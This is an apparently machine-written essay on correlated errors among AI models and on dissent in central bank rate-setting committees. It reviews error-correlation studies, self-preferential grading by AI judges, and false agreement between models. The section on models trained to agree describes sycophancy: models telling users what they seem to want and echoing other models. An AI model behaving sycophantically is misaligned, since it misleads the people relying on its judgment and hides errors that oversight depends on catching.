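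## How often different AI models make the same mistake

Members of a rate-setting committee read much the same data and differ mainly in how they interpret it. An ensemble of AI advisers could replace them only if the models' errors were about as independent as the members'. Researchers have compared language models' mistakes on exam questions, calculations, rough estimates and forecasts, and have repeatedly found that models err together more often than they would by chance. It is harder to establish how much more often, because the studies measure different things and few include people doing the same task.

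### Two models, one wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, made the largest comparison. They used three sets of data:

- The answers of 349 downloadable models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, from a leaderboard at the company Hugging Face.
- The answers of 71 models, many of them proprietary, to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, from Stanford's Helm leaderboard.
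- Ratings by 20 models of how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions. Kim and colleagues rated 450 of these 1,800 pairs by hand, to have something to compare the models with.

For the exam questions, the study counted how often each pair of models gave the same answer when both were wrong. It left out correct answers because two good models agree on most questions by being right.

A Helm question has three wrong options, so two models that each picked one at random would agree 33% of the time. When two models were both wrong, they actually agreed 60% of the time on average. Most Hugging Face questions have ten options, which puts chance agreement at 13%, and the average was 42%. Agreement was higher than chance for every pair of Hugging Face models and for 97.5% of the Helm pairs.

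Kim and colleagues then estimated which features of a pair of models go with higher agreement when both are wrong. A shared developer added 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. A shared base architecture, meaning that both models build on the same underlying design, added 7.6 points on Hugging Face. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where two models of average accuracy from different developers agree on an estimated 60% of their joint mistakes, while two that are both one standard deviation more accurate agree on 74%. On Hugging Face the rise is only from 40% to 45%. Still, someone who buys the two best models from rival companies probably gets a pair with unusually similar mistakes.

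The result was similar for the CVs, where a model's error was its rating minus the human rating. For models of average accuracy from different developers, these errors had a correlation of about 0.65. Part of this correlation comes from the human ratings, because if a rater was too harsh on one applicant, all 20 models appear too generous to that applicant.

Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants its model ranks highest. If the rankings of 20 firms were unrelated, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so not all of the agreement between models was error.

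Wrong options on an exam are rarely equally tempting, to people or to models, so the comparison with random guessing makes the exam results look stranger than they are. Suppose that on every question, 75% of the models that err choose the same wrong option, while 15% and 10% choose the other two. If two models both err and choose independently, they will pick the same wrong option 59.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10²), which is almost exactly the Helm figure.

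*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) splits shared error into two parts: how often both models fail when at least one does, and how often they give the same answer when both fail. Kim and colleagues' averages of 60% and 42% measure only the second. If both models fail in 40% of the cases where at least one does, and their answers then match 60% of the time, they make the same mistake in 24% of the cases where at least one fails. In the other 76%, they disagree, which shows that at least one is wrong. But when a committee chooses between holding its rate and raising it, there is only one wrong answer, so two models that both fail always give the same one.

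Multiple-choice tests can also make errors coincide for reasons unrelated to knowledge. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for common patterns in the errors of 24 models. Apart from overall skill, the largest was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter. It came mostly from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B.

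### Why the best models look most alike

Raw agreement between models rises with their accuracy, even if their errors are unrelated. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). For two models that are right half the time, the figure is 50%. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore proposed a measure of similarity that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

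κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement).

A κ of 0 means that two models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracies would, and a κ of 1 means that they always agree. Goel and colleagues calculate the observed agreement from the probability that each model assigns to each option. They multiply the two models' probabilities for each option, add up the products, and average the sums over all questions. This distinguishes a model that is 99% sure of its answer from one that is 51% sure.

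For the expected agreement on questions with *k* options, they use

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(k − 1),

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models assign to the right answer. The first term is the chance that both are right. The second is the chance that both are wrong and happen to pick the same wrong option.

Suppose two models give the same answer to 76% of a set of four-option questions. If each is right 80% of the time, the expected agreement is 65% and κ is 0.31. If each is right only 60% of the time, the expected agreement is 41%, and the same 76% gives a κ of 0.59.

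Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models on two sets of hard questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, both overall and within individual subjects.

Models also give inflated grades to models similar to themselves. Goel and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-72B to mark free-text answers as right or wrong without an answer key. It marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version with known answers, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. A central bank that uses one model to choose among the recommendations of others should expect the same bias.

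Part of the trend towards similar mistakes among better models could arise even if the models were not becoming more alike. Suppose every model gets the same 5% of exam questions wrong, and the models err independently on the rest. If each model gets 40% of the other questions wrong, the error correlation between two models is 0.07. If the models improve until they get only 5% of those questions wrong, the correlation rises to 0.49. (When answers count only as right or wrong and two models are equally accurate, κ equals the error correlation ρ.) The questions that every model gets wrong are still 5% of the exam, but they now make up about half of each model's errors. The share of questions that both models get wrong has fallen from 20% to 5%.

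Those 5% may be questions with a mistake in the answer key rather than hard questions, since every model that gives the right answer to such a question is marked wrong. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so difficulty is probably not the main reason for the trend. Their finding doesn't rule out answer-key mistakes, which can affect easy questions too.

### Forecasts, and a borrowed figure for people

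Forecasting is closer to what a central bank would want from an AI adviser. Spiro's average correlation of 0.77 comes from 568 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus settled between 2019 and 2025. Spiro gave each question and its background to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro and asked for a probability. The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82, and the correlation was about 0.75 for each of the other two pairs. Some outcomes were probably in the models' training text, so Spiro dropped the 27% of questions on which all three models were very confident and right. The average correlation then rose slightly, to 0.78.

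Spiro compares this with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people and concludes that the models' errors are three to five times as correlated. Spiro cites a 2014 paper for the human range rather than measuring it. That paper is by Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick, who study how to combine people's estimates of quantities. Their 2012 working paper, *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, analyses about 31,700 laboratory estimates of quantities such as temperatures, distances and prices, along with about 28,000 forecasts of the US economy by professional economists. None of these are probabilities of yes-or-no events, so the forecasters' errors don't all contain the same all-or-nothing outcome, which is what pushes Spiro's correlations up.

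We can still roughly estimate how correlated the errors were in the data of Mannes and colleagues. If the members of a large panel are equally accurate, the error of their average is typically √ρ times the error of one member, where ρ is the correlation between members' errors. The error of the economists' average was 79% of the typical economist's error, which implies a correlation of about 0.6 (0.79² = 0.62). In the laboratory, the error of the average was 63% of the typical participant's, which implies about 0.4. These estimates are crude and count any bias that a whole panel shares as correlation, but both are well above the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites.

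The economists were forecasting six months ahead, and an unforeseen recession makes all of them wrong in the same direction. Their 0.6 therefore includes shared bad luck, as Spiro's 0.77 does. The tasks still differ, but this makes 0.6 the better comparison, and using it leaves a much smaller gap between models and people.

Luck can explain only part of the overlap between the errors of Spiro's models. It could account for at most the Metaculus crowd's whole squared error, and after subtracting that, the models' misjudgments still have a correlation of about 0.5. If some of the crowd's error was misjudgment, the correlation is higher. Spiro recorded only the crowd's combined forecast, so nobody can run the same calculation for individual human forecasters on those questions.

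*On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, a working paper from the Philadelphia Fed, finds that the standard formula, which assumes every pair of forecasters has the same error correlation, fits economists' growth and inflation forecasts almost perfectly. Five to ten forecasters provide nearly all the benefit of averaging. We can't infer the size of the correlation from this, because *n* forecasters achieve 1 − 1/n of the possible reduction in squared error whatever the correlation, or 80% for five and 90% for ten.

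Comparable figures for language models forecasting inflation or growth do not seem to exist. Researchers could produce them by having several models answer the same quarterly survey as the economists and scoring everyone against the same outcomes. Unexpected economic events would then affect both groups equally. Collecting enough data would take years, because the models' training data already covers past quarters and only new ones would be a fair test.

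### Calculations, estimates and newer models

Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *The ORCA Benchmark*. They gave 500 practical calculations, such as compound interest and body mass index, to five models, including ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. The models got between 45% and 63% right. The correlations between their right-or-wrong scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.65, which the researchers take as a sign that the models partly complement one another.

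Kohli found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models and called it a severe loss of independence. The two studies differ much more in tone than in their numbers, and if anything, the models in the calculation test were more correlated.

A better reason for optimism is that right-or-wrong scores don't show how a model went wrong. One task was to calculate the balance after 18 months on a $50,000 deposit at 5% interest, compounded weekly. Two of the five models gave the right answer, $53,892.27. Two others were too high, by about $14 and $16, and the fifth was too low by about $2. The median answer was therefore exactly right, even though three of the models were wrong. About two thirds of all errors were slips in arithmetic or rounding, and there is no obvious reason for several models to slip in the same direction.

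Models' errors offset one another much less on questions that call for judgment. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on Fermi estimates, which are rough guesses at quantities that nobody can look up quickly. The correlation between different models' errors, which here reflects both the size and direction of each error, was 0.59. Thirty models with that correlation are equivalent to 1.65 independent ones. Averaging across 15 models did not reduce their bias at all, but would have reduced it almost fourfold if their biases had been unrelated.

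The correlation also varies by subject. Among the 2026 models in Chen's study, which include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, it averaged 0.53 in mathematics, 0.27 in competitive programming and 0.25 on multiple-choice science questions.

| Study | Task | Error correlation | Most that any number of models could be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiro | Yes-or-no forecasts | 0.77 | 1.3 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | Fermi estimates | 0.59 | 1.7 |
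| Herambourg and colleagues | Practical calculations | 0.38 to 0.65 | 1.5 to 2.6 |
| Kohli | Judging pairs of sentences | 0.39 | 2.6 |
| Chen | Mathematics, programming, science | 0.25 to 0.53 | 1.9 to 4 |

The figures for forecasts and Fermi estimates are not directly comparable with the other three, which use right-or-wrong scores. Such scores discard how close a model came to the other result, which lowers the correlation. In Chen's mathematics results, the right-or-wrong scores have a correlation of 0.53, but the underlying continuous scores would have a correlation of 0.78 under the usual assumption that they follow a bell curve. The lower numbers in the table therefore do not show that models are more independent on exam questions than on forecasts.

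### What could cause the overlap

Overlapping training text is an obvious possible cause of shared mistakes. Spiro suggests it, along with similar tuning and similar design, but did not test any of them. Spiro has one piece of evidence that the models picked up their biases from people. Across five topics, the pattern of the models' biases correlated at 0.87 with that of human forecasters on questions settled before ChatGPT's release. But five topics are very few, and the correlation was −0.28 for questions settled later.

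Pairs of models from the same developer err together only slightly more than pairs from rival developers. Two models from one developer usually share private data, design and tuning, so the gap should be much larger if those were the main cause of shared mistakes. Kohli found a correlation of 0.44 for pairs from one developer and 0.39 for the rest. Chen found 0.53 against 0.46 on a mixture of easier tests, and 0.40 against 0.38 on a harder one. The Fermi estimates showed no clear difference. The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's study all came from rival developers, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60.

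Most of the overlap must therefore come from something nearly all models share. That could be public web text, but it could also be the test questions. If a question is hard or misleadingly worded, capable people will get it wrong together too, as the economists did with their forecasts. So a high correlation alone doesn't prove that shared training data is the cause.

Kohli's results suggest that difficulty is not the whole explanation for the correlation between the models' mistakes. Questions that divided people accounted for only a small part of it. Even on questions where at least 80 of 100 people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 independent judges. The models also too readily judged that one sentence contradicted another, which accounted for half of the mistakes on the questions that all nine got wrong. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and a question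 can be easy for people but hard for every language model. The test therefore can't distinguish mistakes caused by this kind of difficulty from mistakes caused by a misconception that the models picked up from text.

Mistakes in the answer key are easier to check for. An audit of the Fermi questions flagged 5.5% of the answers as possibly wrong. Removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only about 5%, so a faulty key was not the main cause of the error.

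Developers may also make their models more alike in post-training by rewarding similar kinds of answers. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among models tuned to follow instructions. In Kohli's experiment, asking the models to reason step by step raised their error correlation from 0.39 to 0.46, and the panel's accuracy fell from 72% to 69%. Perhaps the models had learned to reason in similar ways. Neither result is conclusive, since tuned models differ from untuned ones in many ways. The models' underlying design seems to matter less. Goel and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggests that using Mamba, an alternative to the transformer design behind most language models, may not be enough to make errors more diverse.

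A model trained on another model's outputs can pick up that model's peculiar mistakes as well as the common ones, so a few pairs should overlap far more than the rest. Kim and colleagues found one such pair on Helm. A Google model and one from the company Writer both erred on about 22% of the questions, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues know of no announced link between the two. A common base model, copied outputs or a mix-up in the leaderboard's records could each explain the overlap. But copying between a few pairs cannot explain why every pair on Hugging Face gave the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, unless nearly all developers train on text from the same few models.

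Overlapping training text is still a plausible main cause, but these comparisons do not prove it because none of them varies only the text. Testing this would require training otherwise identical models on separate collections of text.

### How much of the benefit survives

Critics of AI ensembles can point out that a panel gains little at these correlations. If each model typically misses the right interest rate by 30 basis points, and their errors have a correlation of 0.59, as with the Fermi estimates, the average of an unlimited number of models still misses by 23. That figure assumes the models are right on average, but the Fermi panel's bias did not shrink at all. Better models may not help if their remaining mistakes are the ones they share. On monetary policy, the models were all trained on accounts of the same few great inflations, so their errors may overlap more than on exam questions.

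Defenders of AI ensembles can reply that economists' errors are nearly as correlated. At a correlation of 0.62, the average forecast of an unlimited panel of economists who each miss by 30 basis points would still miss by 24, yet central banks continue to consult more than one economist.

They can add that comparing a panel with its best member is too strict a test, because a central bank does not know in advance which adviser will be best. Mannes and colleagues note that Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate of about 50 economists in a *Wall Street Journal* survey for the second half of 2005, but ranked 34th on growth and 32nd on inflation in the next half-year. They found in their data that following the economist with the best recent record cut the typical error by 15%, while averaging all the economists' forecasts cut it by 21%.

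The defenders of ensembles have the better argument about average accuracy. The evidence does not show that models' forecasting errors are much more correlated than economists', and adding another model costs so little that even a small improvement is worthwhile. The critics have a stronger argument about very bad decisions, because averaging helps least when all the models are wrong in the same direction. The greatest danger for a central bank is an episode of inflation unlike any in the training text, but the correlations measured so far come from more ordinary questions.

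## What dissent reveals and agreement hides

When every adviser on a panel is wrong in the same direction, averaging cannot correct the error, so someone has to notice it and object. On a monetary policy committee, the clearest objection is a dissent, a recorded vote against the committee's decision. In an ensemble, a program can log every disagreement between models. But committee members often vote with a majority they doubt, and models often agree because they have made the same mistake.

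### What a dissenting vote can do

A dissenter's position may win at a later meeting. In March 2022 the FOMC raised its rate by 25 basis points, the first increase since the pandemic began. James Bullard, president of the St. Louis Fed, dissented because he wanted 50, as Lacker notes. In May the committee raised the rate by 50.

Dissents can also warn people outside the committee. In October 2014 Narayana Kocherlakota, then president of the Minneapolis Fed, voted against the FOMC's decision. In the Minneapolis Fed's *Statement on Dissenting Vote at October 29, 2014, Meeting* (2014), published two days later, he argued that inflation was too low and that the committee was risking the credibility of its 2% target.

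A majority that faces a dissent also has to explain why it disagrees. The Bank of England's *Minutes of Monetary Policy Committee Meeting 6 and 7 August 2008* (2008) set out cases for raising, cutting and holding the rate, with the main risk of each. Each option had received at least one vote.

A member's vote alone reveals little about their reasons. In *Narratives under the microscope*, Gorduza, Silva Paranhos and Yotzov (2026) used a language model to score 258 statements that members of the Bank of England's MPC made in meetings between 2015 and 2017. Members' views on both growth and inflation predicted votes for a higher rate, but only their views on growth predicted votes for a cut. Outsiders can't see this kind of detail until the Bank publishes its transcripts eight years later.

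### What the split of votes predicts

Economists have tested whether dissents predict a committee's next move. They often summarise the votes by their skew, which is the average rate members voted for minus the rate the committee adopted. If three of twelve members vote for a rise of 25 basis points and the others vote for no change, the skew is 3 × 25/12, or about 6 basis points.

The skew can predict rate changes because committees move in steps. Suppose nine members want to raise the rate by 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 11, 14, 16 and 18 basis points, but have to choose between 0 and 25. The three above 12.5 vote for a rise, so the committee holds by six votes to three. If the next month's data push every member's ideal up by 3 basis points, five members are above 12.5 and the committee raises the rate. The three dissents in the first vote showed that the committee was close to a rise.

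Gerlach-Kristen (2003), in *Monetary Policy Committees and the Benefits of Deliberation*, reports that the distribution of votes helped forecast rate changes at both the Bank of England and Sweden's Riksbank. In her own work on the Bank of England, the skew of the votes predicted the next change even after she allowed for what financial markets expected. *Is There a Limit on FOMC Dissents?* finds that dissents in the United States under Alan Greenspan, chairman from 1987 to 2006, also helped forecast rate changes.

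A few votes show how the measure works and where it fails. They are illustrations and not a representative sample.

| Meeting | Decision | Dissents over the rate | Skew (basis points) | Next change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England, February 2008 | Cut by 25 | One for a cut of 50 | −2.8 | Cut |
| Bank of England, August 2008 | Hold | One for a rise, one for a cut | 0 | Cut |
| Bank of England, late 2015 | Hold | One for a rise | +2.8 | Cut |
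| FOMC, March 2022 | Rise of 25 | One for a rise of 50 | +2.8 | Rise |
| FOMC, April 2026 | Hold | One for a cut | −2.1 | Rise |
| FOMC, July 2026 | Hold | Three for a rise | +6.3 | Rise |

In late 2015, Ian McCafferty voted alone for a rate rise at several meetings, yet the Bank's next move was a cut in August 2016. The consultancy Pantheon Macroeconomics had dismissed speculation about such votes as almost meaningless, according to City AM's *One chart showing why it doesn't really matter*.

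In April 2026 the skew pointed the wrong way because it measures only preferred rates. Three other members dissented at that meeting. They agreed with holding the rate but objected to a hint in the statement that cuts were coming. The same three voted for a rise in July, according to the Federal Reserve (2026), and the whole committee voted for one in September.

A repeat dissenter's vote is less informative than a member's first dissent. In Gerlach-Kristen's model, a member who overestimates the power of interest rates this month will probably do so next month too, which fits the repeated dissents in real voting records. Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack, president of the Cleveland Fed, voted for a rate rise in October 2026. Hammack had recently explained her views at a conference. Cook's vote was her first dissent since she joined the Board in 2022, and Laura Ullrich, a former Richmond Fed economist,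 told Gioino that it was the more surprising of the two.

A member's votes can predict the committee's next move without being right. If one member reacts to the same data sooner than the others, that member's votes will predict theirs even when all of them are wrong. A member who always wants lower rates will have "predicted" every cut. Kocherlakota's 2014 dissent, by contrast, was a fairly good guide to inflation, though a poor one to the committee's next move. The FOMC's next rate change was a rise, in December 2015, but inflation stayed below 2% throughout 2015 and 2016, partly because oil had become cheaper.

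### Dissent at the Federal Reserve since 1936

The history of the FOMC suggests that members do not always dissent when a decision is difficult, so a unanimous vote is not necessarily reassuring. Thornton and Wheelock (2014) compiled every dissent from 1936 to 2013 in *Making sense of dissents*. Dissents were rare for the first 20 years, became more common in the late 1950s and rose sharply in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when inflation and unemployment were both unusually high. At other times the number of dissents was unrelated to either.

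British evidence is similar. Firrell and Reinold (2021), in *Uncertainty and voting in monetary policy committees*, found that MPC members disagreed and dissented about as much when the economy was especially uncertain as at other times.

The Federal Reserve's governors almost stopped dissenting in the mid-1990s. In *The Fed Suffers From Too Much Groupthink* (2021), Thornton counted only two dissents by governors since 1995. MUFG bank's *New Era of Fed FOMC Dissent Expected* (2026) contrasts the three decades of consensus up to 2025 with the previous three, when governors dissented far more often.

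That period of consensus seems to be over. In October 2025 one member wanted a bigger cut and another wanted none. Four members dissented in April 2026, as many as in October 1992, when two wanted lower rates and two objected from the other side. In July 2026 three members dissented at Kevin Warsh's second meeting as chair. The last chair to face as much opposition so early was Paul Volcker in 1979, with two dissents at his first meeting and four at his second, according to figures in Burns (2026), *Early dissents versus Fed chief Warsh are the most since 1970*. Warsh's predecessor, Jerome Powell, faced his first dissent at his eleventh meeting.

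### Two dissents in August 2008

In the summer of 2008 the MPC faced rising inflation and a weakening economy. Inflation had reached 3.8% in June, against a target of 2%. House prices had fallen almost 10% from their peak, and output had grown by only 0.2% in the second quarter. At the August meeting, seven members voted to keep the rate at 5%. David Blanchflower, an outside member, was the only one to vote for a cut. He had wanted a cut of 25 basis points for four months in a row, according to Central Banking's *Bank split three ways for second straight month*.

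The Bank of England's *Inflation Report* (2008) gave the committee's forecast that output would be "broadly flat over the next year or so" and then recover, while inflation would rise further before falling to a little below 2%. Members thought growth was more likely to be below this forecast than above it, and inflation more likely to be above it. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported in *No growth in UK for year* (2008) that the Bank considered a recession unlikely. Mervyn King, the Governor, acknowledged the possibility of "a quarter or two of negative growth", according to a BBC report archived by News Sniffer.

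Blanchflower thought that activity was slowing so quickly that inflation would end up below the target. The majority had named this as the main downside risk in its forecast. Blanchflower had the same information as the others but considered that outcome more likely than they did.

The Bank of England's *Minutes of Monetary Policy Committee Meeting 3 and 4 September 2008* (2008) record that statisticians had revised second-quarter growth down to zero by the September meeting. Blanchflower now wanted a cut of 50 basis points, and the other eight members voted to hold. Less than two weeks later the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. The MPC cut its rate by 50 basis points in October and by another 150 in November, and the rate had reached 0.5% by March 2009. Output fell by about 6%. Inflation peaked at 5.2% in September 2008 and was down to 1.1% a year later.

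Blanchflower was right about the direction, but a cut of 25 basis points in August could not have prevented the recession because it was too small and would have taken effect too late. The dissent would have been more useful as a reason to prepare larger cuts.

The other dissenter that August, Tim Besley, wanted to raise the rate by 25 basis points, as he had in July. He argued that an early rise would stop people from expecting high inflation and so reduce the need for tighter policy later. Inflation kept rising for a while, as he feared, but higher borrowing costs would have made the coming slump worse. By September he had rejoined the majority.

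The August minutes contain one short paragraph on each dissenter's argument. A reader at the time could not reliably tell which of the two was right, and their votes cancelled out, so the skew was zero. Blanchflower's dissent became famous because of what happened next. To find out whether dissenters are usually right, researchers would have to score all dissents, including Besley's and McCafferty's, against later inflation and employment.

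### Why committee members keep quiet

FOMC members disagree more often than they dissent. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, compared the disagreement members voiced in meetings with their official votes. Her later correction lowered the figures for voiced disagreement but did not change her conclusions.

One reason to go along with the majority is that a unanimous decision looks more determined. After the September 2026 rate rise, Warsh said the unanimous vote "shows our resolve" to bring inflation down, according to Xinhua's *U.S. Fed announces 1st interest rate hike in over 3 years* (2026). A close vote can also unsettle investors. A Federal Reserve governor quoted in William Blair's *Dissent at the Fed and What Will Happen in 2026* worried that after a 7 to 5 vote, one member switching sides could change the course of policy.

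Members may also feel that only so many of them can dissent. In the Greenspan years they voted in alphabetical order, and *Is There a Limit on FOMC Dissents?* finds that a member's decision to dissent depended on their place in that order and on how many others had already dissented. A member near the end of the alphabet could therefore vote with the majority despite having the same doubts that led a colleague near the beginning to dissent.

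Careers and reputations matter too. Dissenting may reduce a member's influence, as Howes and colleagues found for the FOMC, and a new member may want to look tough on inflation. Hansen and McMahon, in *In Brief*, examined whether new outside members of the MPC hide their true views on interest rates for this reason. They called these members "delayed doves" because outsiders tended to favour lower rates only after some time on the committee.

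Publicity can encourage or discourage dissent. When a central bank publishes each member's vote, members get credit for independent judgment and blame for mistakes. But people speak less freely when they expect the public to read their words. Howes and colleagues chose FOMC transcripts from before 1990 partly because members then did not expect outsiders to read them soon.

Not everyone thinks dissenters suffer. William Poole, then president of the St. Louis Fed, said in 2006 that unanimity was desirable but that he had an obligation to dissent if he strongly preferred another policy, according to a collection of officials' remarks kept by the research firm Wrightson. In the same collection, a participant recalls that colleagues would pat Jeffrey Lacker on the back at lunch after he dissented.

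### Models trained to agree

Training can affect an AI model's answers in much the way that career concerns affect a person's. In post-training, developers reward answers that people rate highly, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. The model then develops a habit of telling users what they seem to want to hear, which is called sycophancy. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Manav Pandey, *LLMs know they're wrong and agree anyway*, on signs of sycophancy inside models.

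Like a committee member who votes late, a model that reads eight other models' answers before giving its own may also go along with them, for the same reason that it goes along with a user. Models have no obvious equivalent of members' desire to look united in public, unless someone writes it into the models' instructions.

A central bank can avoid most of this pressure by asking each model without revealing what the governor or the other models think, and recording every answer. That is much easier than getting nine people to vote without knowing one another's views. But it only recovers disagreement that the pressure would have suppressed, so it doesn't help if all nine models independently reach the same wrong answer.

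### When two models accept the same false claim

When two models disagree, at least one is wrong, which is a good reason for a person to check the question. When they agree, nothing prompts a check, even if both are wrong. Gorbett and colleagues call it false agreement when two models accept the same false claim, and measure it as the share of all false claims that both accept.

The study tested 15 downloadable models from five families, ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The claims came from five datasets, which covered simple facts, popular misconceptions, yes-or-no questions about a text, whether one sentence follows from another, and whether a film review is positive.

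The researchers obtained each model's verdict in two ways. They asked the model whether a claim was true and recorded the probability it gave to "yes". They also trained small classifiers, called probes, to tell true claims from false ones using the numbers the model computes internally. A "mass-mean" probe compares these numbers with their averages for true and for false claims. A "logistic" probe looks for the combination of numbers that best separates the two groups.

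When asked directly, two models both accepted 30% of the false claims, largely because they said yes too readily. Gorbett and colleagues then raised the threshold for a yes until the models accepted as many claims as the mass-mean probes did. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell to 13.3%, compared with 9.1% for the probes.

The probes did better because they were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those in the models' answers. Even then, disagreement between the two probes exposed only about two fifths of the more accurate one's errors.

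### Testing a claim against its opposite

Someone who does not know the right answers can still catch some of these errors by asking about both a claim and its opposite. In one pair from the study, the first statement is that 61 is less than 72, and the second is that it is greater. A model that accepts both statements must be wrong about one of them, and two models that do so share an error.

Gorbett and colleagues illustrate the method with 100 such pairs, each with one true and one false statement. Suppose two models both accept the false statement in 10 pairs, so false agreement is 10%. In 6 of those pairs, both models also accept the true statement, which is a visible contradiction. In the other 4, both reject the true statement, so their answers are consistent and look the same as a correct verdict.

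Suppose that in another 75 pairs both models accept only the true statement, and that in the remaining 15 they accept no statement in common. The user sees 6 contradictions, 15 pairs without agreement and 79 pairs in which the models agree and are consistent. Four of the 79 are wrong, but the user can't tell from the answers how many are wrong or which ones. Without outside information, the user knows only that there are between 6 and 85 false agreements.

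In the actual data, contradictions revealed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' answers, depending on the dataset, after the researchers corrected for the tendency to say yes. For the probes, the range was 5% to 77%. The test works worst on a system trained to be consistent, because such a system rarely contradicts itself even when it is wrong.

A central bank could ask each model whether inflation will be above 3% in a year, and separately whether it will be 3% or lower. That would catch careless answers but not a shared misjudgment like the MPC's in August 2008, because a model that expected flat output would consistently reject the claim that output was about to fall sharply.

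### Why another model family barely helped

An obvious remedy is to pair models from different families. In the study this made errors less correlated but hardly changed false agreement:

| Probe | Pairing | Error correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | Same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Mass-mean | Different families | 0.26 | 8.9% |
| Logistic | Same family | 0.42 | 8.4% |
| Logistic | Different families | 0.35 | 8.9% |

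The formula for joint errors divides the rate at which two models err together into a part due to chance and a part due to correlation. In this study, chance accounted for about half of false agreement, and changing the model family does not reduce that half.

The increase with logistic probes came from two models that were each the only member of their family, out of five families in all. They could appear only in mixed pairs, and they were less accurate than average. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, false agreement with logistic probes was 8.4% for both same-family and mixed pairs. With mass-mean probes, it still fell from 9.8% in same-family pairs to 8.9% in mixed pairs. The part due to correlation fell from 4.9% to 3.8%, while the part due to chance rose from 4.9% to 5.1%.

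Choosing more accurate models can reduce shared errors more than choosing models from different developers. If two models each wrongly accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, they both accept 9.8% of them. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, but lowering each model's error rate to 15% instead reduces it to 6.8%. The share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs in the study, so a central bank would learn far more by testing a particular pair on questions like its own than by checking who developed the models.

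The result may not carry over to the best current models, which make fewer errors on such claims. If each model errs only 2% of the time, two models will almost never make the same error by chance, so correlation accounts for nearly all false agreement. Reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 then cuts false agreement by about a quarter, from 0.75% to 0.55%, compared with a sixth when models err 20% of the time. However, Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models also tend to make more similar mistakes, so it may be harder to find two whose errors have a low correlation. The researchers also switched off reasoning before answering in the six of the 15 models that could do it.

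Confidence helps somewhat in finding the errors that agreement hides. Gorbett and colleagues ranked the claims that both mass-mean probes accepted by how close the less certain probe came to rejecting them. Among the tenth of claims that came closest to rejection, 23% were false, compared with 10% of all the accepted claims. They also trained a detector on known false agreements, which ranked familiar kinds of claims better than the confidence method did, but new kinds worse.

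The most effective method was to use a more accurate probe to check the claims that less accurate ones had accepted. A central bank that already uses the most accurate models available has no better model to check them with.

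## Whether deliberation improves decisions

Even when the members of a panel share an error, one of them might talk the others out of it, but there is little evidence for this so far. In London, student committees that discussed their decisions did no better than committees that only voted, though their game was simple and nobody had private information. Language models can discuss inflation at any length, and researchers can rerun their meeting without the discussion, which is impossible with the real FOMC.

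### Pooling information and reaching agreement

Discussion can pool information, which makes the decision better, or it can produce agreement, which may leave the decision exactly where it was.

Suppose Erin thinks the right interest rate is 3.8% and Frank thinks it is 4.2%. They talk, find each other equally credible and settle on 4%. Their disagreement is gone, but a program could have reached the same rate without a meeting by averaging their first answers.

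Now suppose the discussion reveals that Erin's estimate comes from a survey of thousands of firms and Frank's from a few phone calls. If Erin typically misses by 10 basis points and Frank by 30, independently of each other, the best weights are proportional to 1/10² and 1/30², or nine to one, and the best compromise is 3.84%. This time the discussion improves the decision by showing how far to trust each estimate. It would also have helped if Frank had found a mistake in Erin's arithmetic.

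Both conversations end in agreement, so agreement alone does not show that anyone learned anything.

### A simulated meeting of the FOMC

An early simulation of the FOMC, *MiniFed* (2024), took AI members through discussion, persuasion and a vote. Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026), in *FOMC In Silico*, went further and compared the same simulated members with and without the discussion. All twelve members run on one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. A meeting has six steps:

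1. **Data.** A program collects the figures available before the meeting, the last FOMC statement, recent news and reports on the regions.
2. **Personas.** For each voting member, the program writes a description of the person's career, concerns and views on policy, based on biographies and speeches. The most recent speeches count most.
3. **Private views.** Each member recommends a rate, gives reasons and states a confidence level between 0 and 100%.
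4. **First round.** The chair names the main tension, such as high inflation in a weakening economy, without revealing a preferred rate. Members then assess the economy in turn but do not mention rates. Junior members speak first, so that they don't simply follow senior ones.
5. **Second round.** The chair sums up, and each member states the rate they now favour.
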